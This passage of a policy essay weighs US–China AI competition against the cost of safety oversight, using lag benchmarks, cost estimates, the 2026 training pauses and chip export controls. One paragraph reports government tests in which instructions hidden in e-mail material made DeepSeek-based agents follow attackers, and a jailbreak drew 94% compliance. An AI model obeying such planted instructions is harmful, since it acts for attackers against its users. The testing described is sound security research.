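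American companies are not steadily improving on safety either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. American companies may keep publishing more safety frameworks than Chinese companies mainly because three American states require them, so the missing Chinese frameworks would be an odd reason to repeal those laws.

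American models also did better than DeepSeek's in security tests. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published the figure in September 2025. Its staff gave agents an ordinary task, such as handling e-mail, and hid an attacker's instructions in the material. In a separate test using a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

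The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in this result. DeepSeek has also replaced the models the department tested. But Chinese testers, who have no such interest, have found similar weaknesses. CAICT tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 models from three companies. Most of the results are anonymized, so Chinese customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and developers that did badly suffer little embarrassment.

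Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors AI models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index, which rises with the model's dangerous abilities and falls with its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports consistently low indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose at first, but some later fell. These declines suggest that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards. However, Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that risk indices had since risen severalfold, so the declines may not have lasted.

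Chinese developers' weaker safeguards used to matter less because their models were too weak to do much damage, but that is no longer a convincing defense when it comes to cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. According to Axios, Chinese laboratories were continuing to improve their models' hacking abilities while some American ones slowed their releases.

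Z.ai did show some restraint. It postponed publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy them and train away the safeguards. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the most capable American models are closed. Careful testing before release is therefore more important in China, but companies there do less of it.

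The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese developers as a group do less about catastrophic risk than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Given xAI's grades, it doesn't show that American companies are careful because they are American. It also doesn't show that carelessness would help China overtake the United States, because most of the missing work is testing and publication, which may take little time.

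### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A careless developer is more dangerous if it is also hurrying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that American talk of a race goes well beyond the evidence that China has joined one. Beijing's focus on spreading AI through the economy is consistent with his view. In 2024, a US congressional commission proposed that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. No comparable Chinese proposal is publicly known.

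Alibaba is the best counterexample. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He called general AI a certainty and only a starting point. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

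Wu was also selling cloud services to an audience of customers, so the speech was partly advertising. But American executives make similar speeches for similar reasons, so there is as much reason to take his seriously as theirs. Other Chinese developers have the same ambition. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in September 2026 that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai had both recently spoken publicly about general AI, while stressing safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

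China's armed forces also want advanced AI. Remler describes their plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI speeds up military decisions, perhaps in a conflict over Taiwan. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government tries to give the military access to commercial advances. Remler concedes that practical difficulties slow this, but argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties.

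A military can want faster targeting and better drones without wanting superintelligence. The Pentagon's memo of January 2026 lists much the same aims. The evidence of Chinese military interest therefore supports preparing for a more capable Chinese army, but it does little to show whether Beijing is trying to win a final race to superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, but their government has not organized a national effort to do so. That could change. A secret project might go unnoticed for a while, as the Soviet germ-weapons program did, although an AI project's chips and electricity use would be hard to hide.

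### Beijing's view of a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the proposal. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Forlini reported that Xi, like Trump, had rejected the idea of a slowdown.

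Guo's answer was less definite than that. Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he didn't comment directly on the proposals for a slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, and Guo may have been replying to that when he spoke of "fear-mongering". His remark shows that Beijing disliked Amodei's essay, but not whether China would consider a slowdown it had helped to design.

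Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). It read the essay as a plan to choke off Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown once the gap had widened. That reading has some basis, since Amodei supports chip controls and wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. On the day his essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere.

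Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers think the United States has long asked for negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relied on pressure when its lead is large. Someone who believes this will distrust an American proposal whenever it comes. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to change the balance of technological power and will follow his own agenda.

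Chinese leaders have also expressed concern about AI independently of American proposals. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi named "loss of control" as a risk of AI. This was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, whose contributors doubted whether he meant the term as Western safety researchers do. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models.

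Given these statements, China probably would not slow down just because American companies did, so premise 2 looks sound for pacing. But Geopolitechs also describes a Chinese argument that a country truly worried about frontier AI would strengthen its domestic governance before asking anything of others. American officials could answer that argument by passing a safety law, whether or not China followed.

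## What oversight costs and how large the American lead is

If China won't slow down just because American companies do, the danger of American oversight depends on how long the rules delay developers (premise 3) and how much time they have to spare (premise 4). Most recent measurements put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Disclosure, testing and audits would probably delay developers by much less than that. A license requirement could delay them longer, depending on what a company may do while it waits.

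### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-weight models* collects the institute's newer comparisons, some of which cover single skills such as hacking.

Two government bodies run their own tests. In April 2026, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports similar tests of a newer Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, with tests ranging from short exercises to a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

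| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, many skills | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many skills | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
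| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

The often-quoted figure of four months is the gap between open and closed models, not the American lead over China. The two gaps are similar because the best open models are mostly Chinese, but they aren't the same, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and Google and OpenAI have published open ones.

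The estimated lag in months also depends on how the analyst compares scores. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely score exactly the same, so the analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the American scores. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is eight months measured from GPT-5 and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

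These figures show how long ago American models passed a given level, not how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model at the time scored 60. After a sudden American advance, the lag in months can stay short while the difference in ability is large.

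Developers' own figures are less reliable. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. The Commerce Department has an interest in such results, but CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that it has never published, so developers couldn't train on those.

Percentages are the least useful measure of the American lead. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. Stanford's number comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) put the best American model at 1,503 points in March and the best Chinese one at 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings,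 a 39-point difference means people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% can't be converted into months, and it has no clear meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers close half of that gap by distilling American models.

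### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Arena's users ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, and level with Sol on text overall, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

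Government testers got a very different result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in software used by Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of them to run arbitrary code, while K3 did so with none. K3 is still dangerous, because it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

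K3 may have caught up on ordinary work but not on the hardest tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. When Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a coffee shop website, most built one that worked fully, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). A task that most models complete can't show which is best. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. A model that learns from a rival's public answers would learn least about the tasks the rival refuses to do.

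Premise 5 says that the leader gains lasting power. That probably depends more on skill at hacking and AI research than on skill at building web pages, and K3 was well behind in hacking. The argument that the leader sets the world's standards depends more on skill at ordinary work, where the American lead is small or gone.

But safety rules would hardly affect the competition for customers. In Businessweek's test, Fable 5 cost $48.99 and K3 cost $11.91. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model. A safety rule that added 2% to Anthropic's costs would make little difference to customers who can already save this much.

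### What current safety bills would cost

Scott Alexander gives the most detailed estimate of that cost in the Astral Codex Ten essay that Rohit Krishnan answered. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that OpenAI would spend $25 million to do the same work and that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1% to the training cost.

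People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that all of it together would add 1% to the cost of training. He adds another 1% for what safety advocates may ask for next, mainly outside audits and chips that report their location. He also assumes that the United States has ten times China's compute. If training becomes 2% more expensive, American developers can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02).

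Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander's figure for the cost of training may be far too high. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, cites a forecast that training will cost $1 billion by 2027. At that price, Alexander's $25 million, multiplied by ten for complexity and delay, would raise the cost of training by 25%. The tenfold advantage would fall to eightfold, a loss of five to ten weeks. Wilson estimates that a good set of tests would cost much less, $235,000, or 0.12% of what it cost to train Google's Gemini. Both writers favor safety rules, and neither measured what a company spent.

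Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's figures but thinks they leave out the main burden. He argues in Strange Loop Canon that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work, because engineers have to wait for reviews and coordinate with more people, and so try fewer ideas. He points out that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and argues that the strain they put on the business is far greater than their 2.5% share of the staff.

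Krishnan is right that money is a poor measure of the burden of oversight. Alexander's 1% figure includes delay but treats it as an expense, and a company can't recover a lost month by spending more. But Krishnan doesn't measure the friction in the Facebook example, and he admits that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough harm to justify the slowdown. He also expects gifted young researchers to avoid companies with more compliance work. A reader who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want responsible development, and that many had ended up at Anthropic.

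California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its effect might be visible in the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the law had slowed developers by a quarter, the top score would have been only about two points lower after eight months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. SB 53 didn't stop progress, but the index can't rule out the kind of friction Krishnan describes.

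### One-off delays and a slower pace

A rule can delay a developer once or slow down everything it does. Suppose a company must test each model for a month before release. If it trains the next model during the tests, every model comes out a month late, but the delay doesn't grow over time. The American lead may shrink by less than a month, because Chinese developers who copy released models have to wait too.

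Now suppose a rule makes all of a company's work 2% slower. The company loses 0.24 months, about a week, in the first year. After five years it has lost 1.2 months, slightly more than the month of testing would have taken.

A rule would slow AI development most if it delayed each model and also stopped work on the next. If a model takes six months to develop and the company must then wait three months for permission to continue, it finishes a model every nine months. In three years it completes four models instead of six, so it is a year behind where it would have been without the rule.

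The table applies this to each step of oversight. The delays are invented, and the results assume that every American frontier developer faces the same rule.

| Step | Assumed effect | Lead lost after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All work 0.5% slower | 2 days | 5 days |
| Testing | One month before each release, while other training continues | Up to 1 month | Up to 1 month |
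| Outside audit | All work 2% slower | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| License to release | Three-month wait, while other training continues | Up to 3 months | Up to 3 months |
| License to continue training | Three-month wait after every six months of work | 4 months | 12 months |
| Ordered pause | One 90-day halt to all frontier training | 3 months | 3 months |

With a lead of six and a half months, the United States could keep every step in place for a year and still be ahead. Requiring a license to continue training would use up the lead in about 20 months. If Krishnan is right and an audit slows all work by 20%, it would delay the United States by more than two months a year and become one of the most damaging steps.

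A pause aimed at a single model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would usually shorten the American lead by less than the table suggests. If Anthropic's best model is a month behind OpenAI's, pausing OpenAI's model shortens the lead by at most a month, because Anthropic's would then be the best American model.

David Sacks has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). On these assumptions, that is a reason to oppose slow licensing or a general pause, but disclosure would take more than ten years to add up to a month's delay. His argument is stronger if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because a month could then matter far more. Even then, a test before public release wouldn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, but a test before internal use would.

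### The training pauses of 2026

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for models the company was preparing to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

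Despite these pauses, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, two days later.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. By 25 September it had stopped other training of its most capable models and any testing or use that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

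Anthropic, another American company, was best placed to gain from OpenAI's pause. By the end of September, its newest model led a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points. GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier in the month, and the best open Chinese models scored about 46 or less. Anthropic had released its model before OpenAI's broader pause began, so the pause can't have caused its lead.

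There is no sign that a Chinese developer overtook the Americans. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months, partly because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The pauses are weak evidence of how far a longer one would set companies back. At the usual pace, models gain about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks. A loss that small would be undetectable, since the plausible range for a single model, GPT-5.5, runs from 155 to 166. The pauses do show that companies can stop part of their training for a few weeks without obviously losing ground to China, and that OpenAI's managers considered the added safety worth the delay. The managers may also have wanted to avoid harsher treatment by Congress.

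### Regulation and innovation in other industries

Some economists have found that regulation greatly reduced innovation in other industries. In 1962 Congress began to require drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards.

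Drug discovery was also slowing in countries without the American law, so Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in a 1978 study. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the American rules, those rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is less than Peltzman's comparison suggests but still a serious loss.

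In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new category of high-risk medical device to American regulators waited about seven months, or 34%, longer for approval than the companies that followed. Regulators who licensed frontier models would always be reviewing something new, so the leading developer might face the longest wait.

Rules that reach many small companies can also do a lot of damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Other changes in the app market may explain some of the decline, but the result supports Vice President Vance's complaint about the law.

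In France, many labor rules take effect when a company reaches 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. They estimated, using a model of the whole economy, that the rules reduced innovation by 5% to 6%. The American state laws also have a threshold, based on revenue, but a company racing to build superintelligence is unlikely to limit its growth to avoid publishing a safety plan.

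Other regulation seems to have done little harm to innovation. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that when an American manufacturing industry's spending to comply with pollution rules rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%. They found little evidence that the number of successful patent applications changed, so companies may have spent the extra research money on meeting the rules instead of on new products.

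The large losses came from requiring approval before sale and from imposing duties on thousands of small companies. They are good evidence against licensing every model and laws like Colorado's original AI Act. None of these studies examined a disclosure or audit rule for a handful of very large companies, so they provide little evidence about the cost of SB 53 or the Illinois audit.

### The effect of chip export controls

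Washington's decisions about chips can change the lead far more than a disclosure law could. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China.

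The fall from tenfold to twofold is about 80 times as large, measured in doublings, as the fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold that Alexander attributes to safety rules. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, as he assumes, allowing the sales would shorten that lead by roughly 8 to 17 months.

The government has since both loosened and tightened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed officials to approve such sales case by case. In August Nvidia still assumed no revenue from Chinese data centers in its forecast for the next quarter, so sales on the scale of those projections don't seem to have followed. In November the department tightened the controls again with its move against renting chips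 abroad. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot had trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and give China more reason to develop its own chips. They also don't prevent distillation, which the Institute for Progress estimates lets Chinese developers catch up by about six and a half months. If better security at American companies prevented even a tenth of that gain, it would offset the time lost to more than two years of a 2% slowdown.

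Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, of inconsistency because they warn that small compliance costs will lose the United States the AI race but support selling China the chips it lacks. Krishnan agrees that there is a lot of motivated reasoning about chip sales. The charge doesn't apply to people who want both strict chip controls and light oversight.

Anyone whose support for oversight depends on the American lead has to decide how large a lead is enough. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, and that the lead should therefore be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing to China leads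 Americans to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. To avoid that, opponents of a rule would have to state how much delay they expect from it and how large a lead would make that delay acceptable.
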